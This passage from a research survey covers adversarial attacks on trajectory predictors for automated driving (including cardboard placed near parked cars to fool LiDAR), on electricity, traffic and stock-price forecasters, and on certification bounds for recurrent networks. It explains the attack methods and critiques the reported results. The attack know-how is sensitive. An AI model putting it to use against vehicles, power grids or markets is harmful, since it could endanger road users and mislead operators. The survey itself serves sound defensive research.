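The attacker has to decide which neighbour the person should collide with, and when. An attack that reduces the distance to every neighbour at every moment wastes effort on people far away, and it caused collisions in 44.7% of cases on the Directional-Pooling model. The full attack gives each combination of neighbour and moment a weight, and adjusts the weights and the shifts together until nearly all the weight is on one neighbour at one moment. It caused collisions in 88.0% of cases. Random noise did so in 17.6%, even though its shifts were almost five times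 as large on average.

The comparison with noise matters because few pedestrians have any reason to mislead a car. Saadatnejad and colleagues note that current methods for locating people have average errors of more than 0.2 metres per frame, so shifts of this size occur without an attacker. Because nobody chooses these errors to do harm, the 17.6% is a better guide than the 88.0% to the effects they might have, although real errors may follow patterns that random noise lacks.

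The attack also did not limit speed or acceleration. Positions in these datasets are usually 0.4 seconds apart, so shifting one position back by 0.2 metres and the next forward by 0.2 metres changes the apparent speed by 1 m/s, most of a normal walking speed. The average shifts were much smaller, and at 4 centimetres the same pattern changes the speed by 0.2 m/s.

To see how much the attack relied on jerky motion, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the altered path before passing it to the Directional-Pooling model. The collision rate fell from 88.0% to 61.6%, then rose to 72.0% when they adapted the attack to the smoothing. Jerky motion therefore explains only a small part of the result.

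Saadatnejad and colleagues do not rule out that the models have learned something about avoiding collisions. In one example, they computed the attack as if the neighbours' predicted paths would stay the same, and it failed because the model moved those paths out of the way. Social Forces, an older model with an explicit rule that keeps people apart, predicted collisions in at most 1.3% of cases when given input changes computed on the other models. Among four of the learned models, transferred changes caused collisions in 41% to 88% of cases. However, the researchers did not attack Social Forces directly, and it is generally less accurate.

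As in the vehicle studies, the predictions depended most on the latest positions, and the attack tended to make its largest changes there.

Against smaller shifts, of up to 3 centimetres, adversarial training reduced the collision rate under attack from 37.3% to 14.7%, while the ADE on unaltered paths rose from 0.57 to 0.60 metres. This result covers only the attack tested, which is one reason other researchers have developed certified trajectory predictors.

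### When the altered past no longer fits the recorded future

The attacks on vehicle models described so far alter a vehicle's past trajectory and compare the model's prediction with the future that followed the original past. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) object that the vehicle may not be able to reach that future from the altered past.

Suppose a car slows to 5 m/s and turns left along a curve with a radius of 10 metres. Its sideways acceleration is 5²/10 = 2.5 m/s², which is comfortable. An attacker alters the approach so that the car arrives at 9 m/s, and the model predicts that it will drive straight on. At that speed the turn would require 8.1 m/s², close to the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road. If the car can't make the turn, it will go straight on, and the prediction is right. The usual error measure would still count it as badly wrong, because the car turned left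 in the original recording.

The remedy is to alter the vehicle's past and future trajectory together. Like Cao and colleagues, Schumann and colleagues change the controls rather than the positions, altering acceleration by at most 2 m/s² and curvature by at most 0.05 per metre at each step. They also require the altered future to stay within 0.9 metres of the recorded route, so that the vehicle can still complete its original manoeuvre.

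The test used Trajectron++ and 1,024 left turns that 16 people had made in a driving simulator, each in front of or behind an oncoming automated car. The model received 1.2 seconds of past motion and predicted the next 1.2 seconds. The table shows attacks that aimed to maximise ADE.

| Attack | ADE | Average acceleration in the altered past |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 m | 0.5 m/s² |
| Positions altered, limit on distance only | 4.05 m | 53 m/s² |
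| Search by Zhang and colleagues' method | 3.07 m | 49 m/s² |
| Controls altered, future unconstrained | 1.03 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| Controls altered, future constrained | 0.25 m | 0.9 m/s² |

The two attacks on positions needed average accelerations of about five times gravity, so we can learn almost nothing about real driving from the large errors they caused. Schumann and colleagues acknowledge that the test put Zhang and colleagues' method at a disadvantage. The method takes its limits from the data, and the simulator data include crashes with extreme accelerations, which loosened those limits.

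The 0.25 metres in the last row probably understates what an attacker could achieve. Under the same constraints, an attack that aimed to maximise the final error produced an ADE of 0.58 metres. An attack that aimed to maximise ADE should have done at least as well, so its search must have missed the worst case. The researchers still measured the error against the recorded future instead of the altered one, so part of that error may reflect a real change in where the car was going.

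An error of 0.58 metres is still five times the error without an attack, but far below 4 metres. The reported error can therefore depend heavily on whether the altered vehicle could exist and still do what it originally did.

Schumann and colleagues also introduce an attack in which the turning car hits the automated car while the prediction still looks safe. The attack put about 72% of the altered turns on a collision course, but only about 2% of the model's predicted paths included a collision. These runs did not require the turning car's future path to stay near the recorded route.

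This attack may not mislead the model in the usual sense. It shifted the past positions by only 2 to 3 centimetres on average, so the approach looked almost normal and the important change came after the prediction. No model can rule out, from past positions alone, that a driver will suddenly turn into the path of an oncoming car. The result still suggests that the model gives such dangerous futures too little weight. The count also assumes that the automated car continues along its recorded path without reacting.

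### From a wrong prediction to braking or a collision

Whether a wrong prediction causes harm depends on how the planning software responds. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which a vehicle drove straight ahead in the lane beside the automated car. An attack that moved the vehicle's positions by at most 0.5 metres raised the predicted path's average deviation to the left from 0.18 to 1.27 metres, so the vehicle appeared to be changing lanes. Under the planning rules of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, the automated car would brake at 12 m/s², more than the software's maximum for normal driving. With the training-time defences, the braking fell to 6 m/s².

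In another case, the attack hid a real lane change, so the automated car could only detect it 2.5 seconds later than it otherwise would have. The defences did not help because the altered path was already smooth.

The researchers also attacked Apollo 6.0 in a driving simulator. The system used an LSTM with two seconds of history, and a fake lane change made the simulated car brake. The demonstration is evidence that the attack works on a complete driving system, but it does not include a success rate.

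Cao and colleagues connected the prediction model to two planners. One follows fixed rules, and the other uses model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly looks for the best path over the next few seconds. In the open-loop test, the car made one six-second plan and followed it to the end. In the closed-loop test, it made a new plan every half second. The table gives their counts of scenes, out of 150.

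| Outcome | Rules, open loop | MPC, open loop | Rules, closed loop | MPC, closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 26 | 10 | 12 | 7 |
| Car leaves the road | – | 43 | – | 23 |

Frequent replanning prevented many of the failures because new predictions corrected earlier ones. The closed-loop figures are more realistic, since real cars replan. The rule-based planner always kept to the middle of the lane, so it never left the road but could not swerve to avoid a head-on collision.

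Even the closed-loop figures are uncertain. The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, so a driver behind the automated car could not react when it braked, and some of the rear-end collisions might not have happened in real traffic. The results also don't include a count of failures without an attack, so it is unclear how many of the 12 collisions the attack caused.

### Objects beside a parked car

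It is difficult for an attacker to drive a computed path to within a few centimetres, and the path may not work if the automated car drives at an unexpected speed. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that requires no driving by the attacker, who places objects such as pieces of cardboard around a parked car and waits for an automated car to pass.

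The perception software fits a box around each object it detects. LiDAR reflections from the cardboard can shift or rotate the box around the parked car. If the box moves by half a metre in half a second, the tracking software records a speed of 1 m/s, and the prediction model may extend that motion into the road. The automated car then brakes or swerves to avoid the parked car.

Lou and colleagues search for the cardboard positions in two stages. They first use PGD to find which shift of the parked car's detected box, at one chosen moment, would bring that car's predicted path closest to the automated car's planned path. They average over many possible speeds so that the result does not depend on a single speed. They then look for places where cardboard would produce such a shift. The attacker needs full knowledge of the detection, tracking and prediction models and must collect LiDAR data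 at the site beforehand.

On nuScenes scenes, the attack reached a collision rate of up to 63%. The parked car never moves, so these are collisions only with the path that the automated car predicts for it. The danger comes from the automated car's response, which included sudden braking, acceleration and lane changes.

The researchers also used a real test car. In a preliminary experiment, they placed two pieces of cardboard at random, and the software predicted that the parked car would move, but in a harmless direction. Positions found by exhaustive search made the planning software brake suddenly, but posed no threat when the car approached faster. The full method, which accounts for changes in speed, worked at various speeds and succeeded more often than random placement or exhaustive search.

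Yu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving*, found that the 2024 attack depends heavily on the automated car's exact position. When the car was 0.1 metres from the expected point, the average distance between the predicted and planned paths rose from 7.2 to 10.3 metres, above the 8.9 metres without an attack. Their method aims to shift the box at five consecutive moments, and it kept the average distance below 7.5 metres when the car was up to 1 metre from the expected point.

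On 50 nuScenes scenes, the newer attack caused predicted collisions in 64% of cases, compared with 42% for the 2024 method and 27% for a random search. Averaged over four consecutive predictions, the rates were 53% for the newer attack and 26% for the 2024 method. The advantage largely disappeared when the researchers reused the cardboard positions against AgentFormer. The newer attack brought the paths closer together, but it caused predicted collisions in 26% of cases, compared with 28% for the 2024 method.

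Yu and colleagues describe their attack as insensitive to the size and angle of the objects. The average distances support this, but the collision rate ranged from 40% to 70% across sizes and from 46% to 72% across angles. With only 50 scenes, some of this variation is probably chance. They simulated the LiDAR reflections from the cardboard, so the results do not show that the newer method would work with real objects.

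The experiments differ in how much of the chain from sensor to vehicle they tested together:

| Experiment | Perception attacked | Prediction | Planning | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 6.0, altered driving (2022) | no | yes | yes | simulated |
| AdvDO with two planners (2022) | no | yes | yes | simulated |
| Cardboard, test car (2024) | yes | yes | yes | real |
| Cardboard, five moments (2025) | yes, with simulated reflections | yes | yes | none, recorded scenes |

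Only the 2024 test-car experiment covers the whole chain with physical objects and a moving vehicle. It used a research car with a custom-built LiDAR system and gave the attacker full knowledge of the software, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work against a commercial car. Many commercial cars also use cameras or radar, which cardboard might affect differently.

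The evidence described here comes from experiments on recorded scenes, in simulators and with a test car, not from incidents on public roads, so it cannot show whether anyone has used such an attack in traffic.

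## Attacks on time-series forecasts

A driver can change the input to a trajectory model by steering differently, but an attacker who wants to change the input to a load or price forecaster has to tamper with a meter, a sensor or the connection that carries the readings, or trade until the recorded prices move. Most studies of attacks on forecasts assume that the attacker can alter the recorded history by a limited amount, without examining how. They then measure how much worse the forecast becomes.

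### What the attacker wants from a forecast

A forecast is a number, a sequence of numbers or a probability distribution. Even a tiny change to the input usually changes the forecast slightly, and there is no decision threshold to cross.

An untargeted attack tries to make the forecast as wrong as possible. If x is the recorded history, δ the change, f the model and y the true future, the attacker's problem is:

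maximise L( f(x + δ), y ), with the size of δ at most ε

The loss L is usually the mean squared error (MSE). In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a forecast t and tries to bring the model's output close to it:

minimise L( f(x + δ), t ), with the size of δ at most ε

Suppose a model forecasts a demand of 100 megawatts and the true demand is 104. The forecast is already too low, so an untargeted attack increases the squared error fastest by lowering the forecast further. If the true demand were 97, the attack would raise the forecast instead. An attacker who wants the grid operator to have too little generation ready therefore needs a targeted attack, for example with t set to 80 megawatts.

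The two attacks also need different information. Experiments can take y from recorded data, but a real attacker would not have it yet. An attacker who aims for a target such as "20% below the model's own forecast" does not need y. A grid operator soon learns the true demand and can compare it with the forecast. A run of unusually large errors might therefore reveal an attack, but only after the operator has acted on the first bad forecasts.

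Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, define a successful attack using two thresholds, one for acceptable error before the input is changed and one for unacceptable error afterward. In practice, they and most other researchers report the average increase in error. An average increase of 10% could mean that every forecast became slightly worse or that a few became useless.

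### Early gradient attacks

In *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression*, Mode and Hoque (2020) applied two attacks from image recognition, FGSM and the basic iterative method (BIM), to a CNN, an LSTM and a GRU. BIM works like PGD but starts from the original input instead of a random point.

The experiments used two datasets. The first records one household's electricity use over almost four years, and the models predicted the next hour's power from the previous 14 hours. The second holds five years of Google share prices, and the models predicted the next day's opening price from the previous 60 days. The attacks could change each input value by up to 0.2. The table shows how much the attacks raised the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the MSE.

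| Model | Household power, FGSM | Household power, BIM | Google shares, FGSM | Google shares, BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 19.9% | 25.9% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| LSTM | 12.3% | 22.9% | 12.9% | 27.2% |
| GRU | 11.0% | 21.7% | 13.1% | 28.9% |

Mode and Hoque call the changes imperceptible, but 0.2 may be a large change. If the inputs run from 0 to 1, as the rescaled share prices in their examples suggest, 0.2 is a fifth of the range. They also did not test random changes of the same size, so the results do not show how much of the extra error came from how the changes were chosen.

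Attacks computed on one model also worked on the others. Transferred BIM attacks raised the RMSE by 11% to 19% on household power and by 16% to 24% on Google shares. Attacks computed on the CNN transferred best.

Some individual forecasts changed much more than the average. BIM lowered the CNN's forecast for one hour from 2.10 to 0.37 kilowatts and raised its forecast for another from 4.51 to 6.94 kilowatts. Mode and Hoque warn that errors like the first could lead to a power outage. But a grid operator plans for the total demand of many thousands of households, so an attacker would have to shift many forecasts in the same direction.

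*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta, 2024) used the same two attacks on an LSTM that forecasts the same household's daily power use. Its abstract reports that defences, including adversarial training, lowered the RMSE by 72.41%. This percentage is hard to interpret without the error before the attack. If an attack raised the RMSE from 0.08 to 0.40, for example, a 72% cut would bring it down to 0.11, still above the original 0.08.

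### Forecasts that are probability distributions

Many forecasting models output a distribution instead of a single value, so that the user can see how uncertain the forecast is. In *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020) attacked LSTMs of this kind. The LSTMs were modelled on DeepAR, a forecasting model that Amazon includes in its SageMaker toolkit.

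At each step, the LSTM outputs the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a distribution for the next value. The program draws a random value from that distribution, feeds it back in as the next input, and repeats this to the end of the forecast period. Each run produces one possible future, so thousands of runs give an estimate of the distribution of possible futures.

The attacker chooses a number χ to compute from each possible future, such as the demand at a certain hour or the return on a share after ten days. The attack then tries to move the average of χ towards a target t:

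minimise the distance between E[ χ(Y) ] and t, with the size of δ at most ε

Here Y is a random future drawn from the model's forecast for x + δ, and E is the average over all such futures. A gradient attack requires the derivative of this average with respect to each input, but the average has no exact formula, and a random draw has no obvious derivative.

Dang-Nhu and colleagues avoid this problem by writing each draw as y = μ + ησ, where η is a random number that does not depend on the input. Once η is fixed, y is an ordinary function of the network's outputs. Suppose μ is 10, σ is 2 and η is 0.5, so y is 11. If a change to the input raises μ to 10.1 and σ to 2.2, y becomes 11.2. Averaging such changes in y over many values of η gives the gradient. An older method, which estimates the gradient from the probabilities of the sampled futures, gave weaker attacks.

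On electricity data from 370 customers, the model used 168 hourly values to predict the next 24. The attacker tried to raise or lower the forecast for the 18th hour by half. With changes to the input limited to ε = 1.0, the forecast fell by at least 20% in 70% of the test cases. If this limit uses the same relative measure as the study's experiments on share prices, it allows a change of about 7.7% to each of the 168 readings. The attacker set the target relative to the model's own forecast, and so did not need to know the true demand.

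### From a wrong forecast to a losing trade

In the same study, the researchers also measured how forecast errors affect trading profits. They trained models on the daily prices of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and tested them on data from 1993 to 2000. A simulated trader bought the ten shares with the highest forecast returns over the next ten trading days and sold short the ten with the lowest, which is a bet that their prices will fall. Without an attack, this strategy gained an average of 9.55 per thousand over each ten-day period, or about $9,550 on an investment of $1 million.

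The attack altered price histories to reverse the model's ranking of shares by forecast return. Suppose the model correctly forecasts that share A will rise by 3% and share B will fall by 2%. The trader buys A, sells B short and profits from both. If the attack swaps the two forecasts, the trader buys B, sells A short and loses on both. Prediction error alone would be a poor guide to this loss, because an attack that raised every forecast by the same amount would increase the error without changing the ranking or the trades.

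Dang-Nhu and colleagues report that a change of size 0.016 was enough to turn the trader's gains into losses. Size here is the L2 norm of the relative price changes, so 0.016 allows a shift of 1.6% in one price, about 0.5% in each of ten prices, or 0.16% in each of 100 prices.

The attack in this test computes its targets from the true future returns, which a real manipulator would not know. Someone who knew those returns could make far more money by trading on them. The result therefore shows how sensitive the strategy is to small changes in past prices, but not what a real manipulator could achieve.

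The test also leaves out the cost of moving prices. The researchers imagine a manipulator who trades shares to change their recorded prices, but moving a large company's share price by even 0.5% for ten days could be very expensive. Such trades would probably also affect later prices, which the experiment held fixed. Tampering with the trader's data feed might be cheaper, but the trader could discover it by comparing the feed with another source.

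### Altering related series

Forecasters often predict many series together because one helps predict another. For example, if traffic builds up on a feeder road, the motorway it leads to will probably be busy soon. An attacker who fakes a jam in the feeder road's sensor data might therefore raise the traffic forecast for the motorway without changing the motorway's own data.

In *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, Liu, Park and colleagues (2022) tested this indirect attack on DeepVAR, a version of DeepAR that predicts several series at once. The attacker aims for a target forecast, as in the 2020 study, but under three limits. The attacker can't change any reading by more than a set amount, can alter at most κ series, and can't alter the history of the series whose forecast is being attacked.

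Trying every choice of series would take too long, so the researchers used two shortcuts. The deterministic attack runs PGD on all the series, then keeps only the changes to the κ series it altered most. The probabilistic attack learns a probability of altering each series and what changes to make, then draws an attack at random. Its limit applies to the average number of altered series, so a single draw can alter more than κ.

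The model predicted ten series, and the researchers measured its error with the weighted quantile loss. This loss compares the true value with several quantiles of the forecast distribution, such as the level that the true value should stay below nine times out of ten.

On electricity data, the deterministic attack raised the loss from 0.285 to 0.341 by altering one other series and to 0.577 by altering five. The probabilistic attack raised it from 0.291 to 0.914 by altering five. On road traffic data, however, the deterministic attack slightly improved the forecasts when it altered one or three series, lowering the loss from 0.228 to 0.219 and 0.215 respectively. The attack pushes the forecast towards its target rather than away from the true value, so it can accidentally correct an existing error.

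Liu and colleagues conclude that the probabilistic attack is generally stronger. It was stronger on the electricity data, but on the traffic data the deterministic attack did more damage when it altered five or more series.

They tested two defences. Randomised smoothing here means averaging the forecasts for many noisy copies of the input. Mini-max defence, their name for a form of adversarial training, alternates between training a generator to produce damaging changes and training the forecaster to predict well despite them. The table shows the loss under the probabilistic attack.

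| Other series altered | Electricity, no defence | Electricity, smoothing | Electricity, mini-max | Traffic, no defence | Traffic, smoothing | Traffic, mini-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 9 | 1.03 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.19 |

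Mini-max training worked very well on the traffic data, where the loss stayed below 0.2 however many series the attack altered. On the electricity data, both mini-max training and smoothing made the forecasts worse when the attack altered one series, and mini-max training also made them worse when it altered three. Smoothing gave no consistent protection against larger attacks. The smoothed model was also trained on noisy data. A model trained on noisy data without smoothing often did about as well, so the training may account for much of the benefit.

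The indirect attack depends on the attacker knowing how the forecaster relates the series to one another. Liu and colleagues also computed an attack on a model that predicts only one of the other series, then gave the altered series to DeepVAR. This raised the loss from 0.288 to 0.322, while an attack computed on DeepVAR itself raised it to 0.390.

The study's motivating example is an investor who trades in some shares to distort the forecast for another. Its datasets cover electricity, road traffic, taxis and web traffic, but not share prices, so the results do not show whether such an attack would work in a market.

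### One reading in many windows

A deployed forecasting model makes a new forecast at every time step from a window of recent readings. Consecutive windows overlap, so the same reading appears in many of them. Most earlier attacks compute a separate change for each window, so they can change the same reading in different ways.

Suppose each window holds three hourly readings, and the reading for hour 3 is 100 megawatts. The attacker may change it by up to 10%. For each window, the table shows how raising this reading would affect the forecast error and what a separate attack on that window would do.

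| Window | Hours in the window | Effect on error of raising hour 3 by 1 MW | Value of hour 3 after a separate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | +4 | 110 MW |
| B | 2, 3, 4 | −1 | 90 MW |
| C | 3, 4, 5 | +2 | 110 MW |

If the effects are proportional to the change, the separate attacks add 40, 10 and 20 to the three errors, for a total of 70. But the operator's database holds only one value for hour 3. An attacker would have to change it from 110 to 90 after the first forecast and back to 110 after the second, which would be hard to do and easy to notice.

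Su and colleagues require each reading to carry the same change in every window. For the reading at time t, the attacker looks for the single change pₜ that solves:

maximise the sum of L( f(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ ) over all windows i that contain time t

In the example, the three effects add up to +5, so the attacker raises the reading to 110 in all three windows. The error rises by 40 in window A, falls by 10 in window B and rises by 20 in window C, a net increase of 50. The impossible attack would increase it by 70.

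The full method computes the gradient for every window, adds up the gradients for each reading, and moves the reading one step in the resulting direction. It repeats this ten times, with steps of 1% and a limit of 10% per reading. Most readings appear in 96 windows because each window in the experiments holds 96 readings.

The researchers tested four recent forecasters, including a recurrent network and a transformer, on three public datasets. The table shows the average increase in MSE. The "best other attack" is the strongest of eight existing methods that the researchers adapted to meet the same requirement.

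| Data | Unified attack, white-box | Best other attack, white-box | Unified attack, transferred | Best other attack, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformers | 10.9% | 6.4% | 6.5% | 4.3% |
| Electricity consumption | 25.7% | 8.4% | 8.0% | 4.4% |
| Road traffic | 9.5% | 3.1% | 2.1% | 0.6% |

These increases are modest. A 25.7% rise in MSE corresponds to a rise of about 12% in RMSE, the measure that Mode and Hoque used. The electricity average also depends heavily on the transformer iTransformer, whose MSE rose by 55.6%, while that of the other three models rose by 15% to 24%. Some transferred attacks lowered the target model's error. On the traffic data, for example, changes computed on a convolutional network reduced the recurrent network's error by 2.7%.

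The comparison favours the new method because the researchers made the existing attacks consistent by picking one of the contradictory changes for each reading at random. In the example above, this could put window B's 90 megawatts in all three windows, which would lower the total error. The gap therefore shows that planning for the overlap helps, but not that the new method is better in general.

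The attack also still relies on future data. To choose the change to one reading, it uses every window containing that reading, along with the true values that follow each window. The last of these windows starts at the reading and runs for 95 more steps, and 96 true values follow it. With hourly data, the attacker would have to know the next 191 readings, about eight days' worth. Someone who tampers with a meter today can make the change consistent but cannot choose it this well.

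### Choosing when to attack in real time

An attacker who acts as the data arrive knows only the past. *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation and also limits the attacker to acting at about one time step in ten at most. The attacker must decide immediately whether to act or wait for a better opportunity.

The target is a CNN that forecasts household electricity use one step ahead. A separate method gives each forecast a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true value with a set probability. The attacker keeps a record of recent interval widths and attacks when the current one is among the widest 10%. Because the threshold moves with the recent data, the attacker can attack about as often as intended without seeing future data. The attacker computes the change to the input with FGSM, BIM or a related gradient method.

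This rule attacks when the forecast is most uncertain, although Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues describe it as attacking when the model is most confident. A wide prediction interval normally means low confidence. A model that expects demand between 1 and 5 kilowatts is less certain than one that expects between 2.9 and 3.1. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues also write that intervals widen in volatile periods, which agrees with the usual reading.

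The main result is hard to interpret. The factor of up to 2.42 by which, according to the abstract, the attack can increase prediction error is relative to the error under another attack, which is based on Krishan and colleagues' method and does not choose which time steps to attack. The study measures error only at the attacked steps and does not report the error at those steps without an attack.

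Uncertain moments are usually harder to forecast. If the error without an attack were 0.20 at uncertain moments and 0.08 on average, an attack on uncertain moments that had no effect would look 2.5 times as strong as an equally ineffective attack spread across all moments.

The results suggest that this explains part of the advantage. On one household's data, tripling the size of the FGSM changes from 0.05 to 0.15 raised the RMSE under the selective attack by only 17%, from 0.253 to 0.297, while the RMSE under the other attack doubled, from 0.117 to 0.237. If the changes caused most of the error at the chosen moments, tripling their size should have had a larger effect.

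FGSM needs the true value to compute the error, but the next reading has not arrived when the attacker acts, and the paper does not explain what the attacker uses instead. The attack also alters the input only at the steps it selects. If this means that a reading altered in one window returns to its original value in the next, the attack has the inconsistency that Su and colleagues describe.

Waiting for a good moment to attack is still reasonable, and many of the chosen moments fell in periods of peak demand, when a forecast error might do the most harm. To measure how much the timing helps, researchers would have to compare the error with and without the attack at the same moments.

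### Attacks on the frequencies in a series

A time series can be written as a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the Fourier transform computes the strength of each wave. In electricity demand, a slow wave might follow the seasons and a faster one the daily cycle, while the fastest waves capture sudden jumps. An attack that adds rapid jitter to a smooth series may be easy to spot, because it strengthens fast waves that were weak in the original.

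Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fre-CW*, combine two losses in a targeted attack:

L = α · L_freq + (1 − α) · L_time

L_time grows with the size of the change to the input and with the distance between the forecast and the attacker's target. L_freq measures the same two quantities after a Fourier transform. The weight α balances L_time and L_freq, and values between about 0.5 and 0.7 usually worked best. The attack lowers the combined loss in up to 100 steps and keeps each input value within 0.25 of the original on a normalised scale.

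The attacked models were PatchTST, a transformer, and DLinear, a much simpler linear model. On electricity data, the average distance between PatchTST's forecast and the attacker's target was 0.247 before the attack. PGD reduced it to 0.185, the attack without the frequency loss to 0.164, and the full attack to 0.154. The frequency loss also slightly improved the attack on the other five datasets. DLinear was vulnerable too, so the weakness is not specific to transformers.

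These distances do not show how much harm the attack would cause, because the target was the true future value plus 10%. Suppose the true value is 100 and the model forecasts 90. The attacker's target is 110. If the attack raises the forecast to 102, the distance to the target falls from 20 to 8, which counts as a large success, but the forecast is now more accurate. A better test would set the target relative to the model's own forecast, as Dang-Nhu and colleagues did for electricity, because an attacker could compute that target.

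Feng and colleagues also ran untargeted attacks on PatchTST with two of the datasets, and state that their method did better than FGSM and PGD. Their results support this only on ETTh2, where the full attack raised the MSE from 0.274 to 0.523, compared with 0.461 for PGD. On ETTh1, PGD raised the MSE more, from 0.382 to 0.574, compared with 0.513 for the full attack.

Su and colleagues also used ETTh1, the electricity-transformer dataset, and the unified attack raised the MSE on it by an average of 10.9%. Here, PGD raised the MSE by 50%. The gap shows how strongly the result depends on what the attacker may do, but it does not measure how much consistency weakens the attack, because the models and the limits on the changes also differ.

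### Pretrained forecasters and working systems

Some newer forecasters are pretrained on a large collection of unrelated series, and others adapt a language model to numerical data. None of the experiments described here tests either kind. PatchTST and iTransformer are modern designs, but they lack this sort of pretraining. Pretraining might make a forecaster less sensitive to quirks in one dataset. It could also help an attacker, because anyone can run a white-box attack on a model with public weights, and an organisation that uses the model without further training has exactly those weights.

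In all of these studies, the researchers used recorded data and attacked their own copies of the models, not a forecaster that a grid operator, road authority or trading firm was using. DeepAR is in a commercial toolkit, so companies have access to this type of model, but a working system may also check its readings against other sensors, combine several forecasts or have staff review unusual ones. The experiments did not include these safeguards or show whether anyone has attacked a forecaster in use.

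## Certificates from bounds on a recurrent network

If an input can shift by any amount up to a limit, a certificate has to cover infinitely many changes, which can't be checked one by one. Bound propagation instead computes limits on the network's values, from the input through to the final scores. In *POPQORN*, Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019) describe their method as the first to provide such a guarantee for recurrent networks, including LSTMs and GRUs.

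### Bounding a two-step network

The earlier network, hₜ = tanh(xₜ + 0.5hₜ₋₁), starts with a state of 0 and receives two inputs, 1 and then 0. Its state after the second step is 0.36. In this example, the model raises an alarm if this state is above 0.2, and an attacker can shift each input by up to 0.1.

The verifier (the program that computes the certificate) starts with input intervals of 0.9 to 1.1 for x₁ and −0.1 to 0.1 for x₂. Because tanh is increasing, the first hidden state, h₁, lies between tanh(0.9) = 0.716 and tanh(1.1) = 0.800. The number that enters the second tanh, x₂ + 0.5h₁, then lies between 0.258 and 0.500.

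Next, the verifier draws one straight line below each tanh curve and one above it. The lines only need to hold within the interval. Between 0.9 and 1.1, the chord joining the ends of the curve lies below it:

tanh(y) ≥ 0.716 + 0.421(y − 0.9)

The verifier then works backwards from the output. The lower line for the second tanh limits h₂ in terms of x₂ and h₁, and the lower line for the first tanh replaces h₁ with an expression in x₁. The result holds for every allowed input:

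h₂ ≥ 0.175 + 0.182x₁ + 0.866x₂

At the original inputs the right-hand side is 0.357. The worst case lowers both inputs by 0.1, which reduces the right-hand side by 0.1 × (0.182 + 0.866), or about 0.105. The final state is therefore at least 0.25, and no allowed change can stop the alarm.

Intervals alone would give the same answer in a network with a single unit, but they lose information when there are more units. Suppose two hidden units both equal x₁ and the output is the first minus the second. The output is always 0, but if each unit is bounded only by the interval from 0.9 to 1.1, the output could be anything from −0.2 to 0.2. Working backwards avoids this because the two copies of x₁ cancel. Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured the effect on recordings of spoken digits. When they used intervals instead of lines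 for part of the audio processing, the share of recordings they could certify at one noise level fell from 70% to 20%.

### Where the norm enters

Most networks read several numbers at each step and give one score per class. For a two-step network, the same procedure gives an upper limit on the score of class i:

Fᵢ ≤ A₁·x₁ + A₂·x₂ + c

A₁ and A₂ are lists of coefficients, one for each input number. If the attacker can change the input at each step by at most ε, the largest value the right-hand side can take is:

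A₁·x₁ + A₂·x₂ + c + ε(‖A₁‖ + ‖A₂‖)

where x₁ and x₂ are now the original inputs. The double bars stand for the dual norm, which depends on how the perturbation set measures size. If the set limits the largest single shift (L-infinity), the dual norm is the sum of the coefficients' sizes. For an L2 limit it is the ordinary length, and for an L1 limit it is the largest single coefficient. With coefficients of 3 and −4 at one step and ε = 0.1, that step adds 0.7, 0.5 or 0.4 respectively.

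The lower bound on a score subtracts a term of the same kind. The verifier certifies the input if the correct class's lower bound is above every other class's upper bound. To find the certified radius, Ko and colleagues repeat the calculation, raising ε after a success and lowering it after a failure.

Each time step has its own limit ε, so the formula adds one term per step. A verifier that covers changes to only one step can fix the other inputs and leave out their terms.

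### Why longer sequences are harder to certify

A straight line fits a short piece of a curve better than a long one. The verifier's interval for a hidden state is usually a little too wide, so the lines at the next step cover a longer piece of the curve and fit it less well. This makes the next interval even wider, so the error grows with every step.

Ko and colleagues tested their method on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They cut each image into 4, 7 or 14 slices, which the network read one after another. The table shows the average size of the changes, measured in the L-infinity norm. The estimate comes from sampling gradients and is not guaranteed.

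| Network | Slices | Certified radius | Estimate of smallest harmful change | Change found by attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 64 units | 4 | 0.022 | 0.110 | 0.296 |
| Plain, 64 units | 7 | 0.013 | 0.101 | 0.266 |
| Plain, 64 units | 14 | 0.009 | 0.126 | 0.327 |
| LSTM, 32 units | 4 | 0.020 | 0.077 | 0.255 |
| LSTM, 32 units | 7 | 0.017 | 0.092 | 0.264 |
| LSTM, 32 units | 14 | 0.010 | 0.122 | 0.315 |

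When the number of slices rose from 4 to 14, the certified radius fell by half or more, but the attack still needed changes at least as large. Cutting an image into more slices gives the attacker no extra freedom under this norm, because the same limit applies to the same 784 pixels. The networks differ, so the comparison is not exact, but the radius most likely fell because the bounds became looser. For the plain network with 14 slices, the attack needed a change about 38 times the certified radius, and the smallest harmful change could be anywhere between the two.

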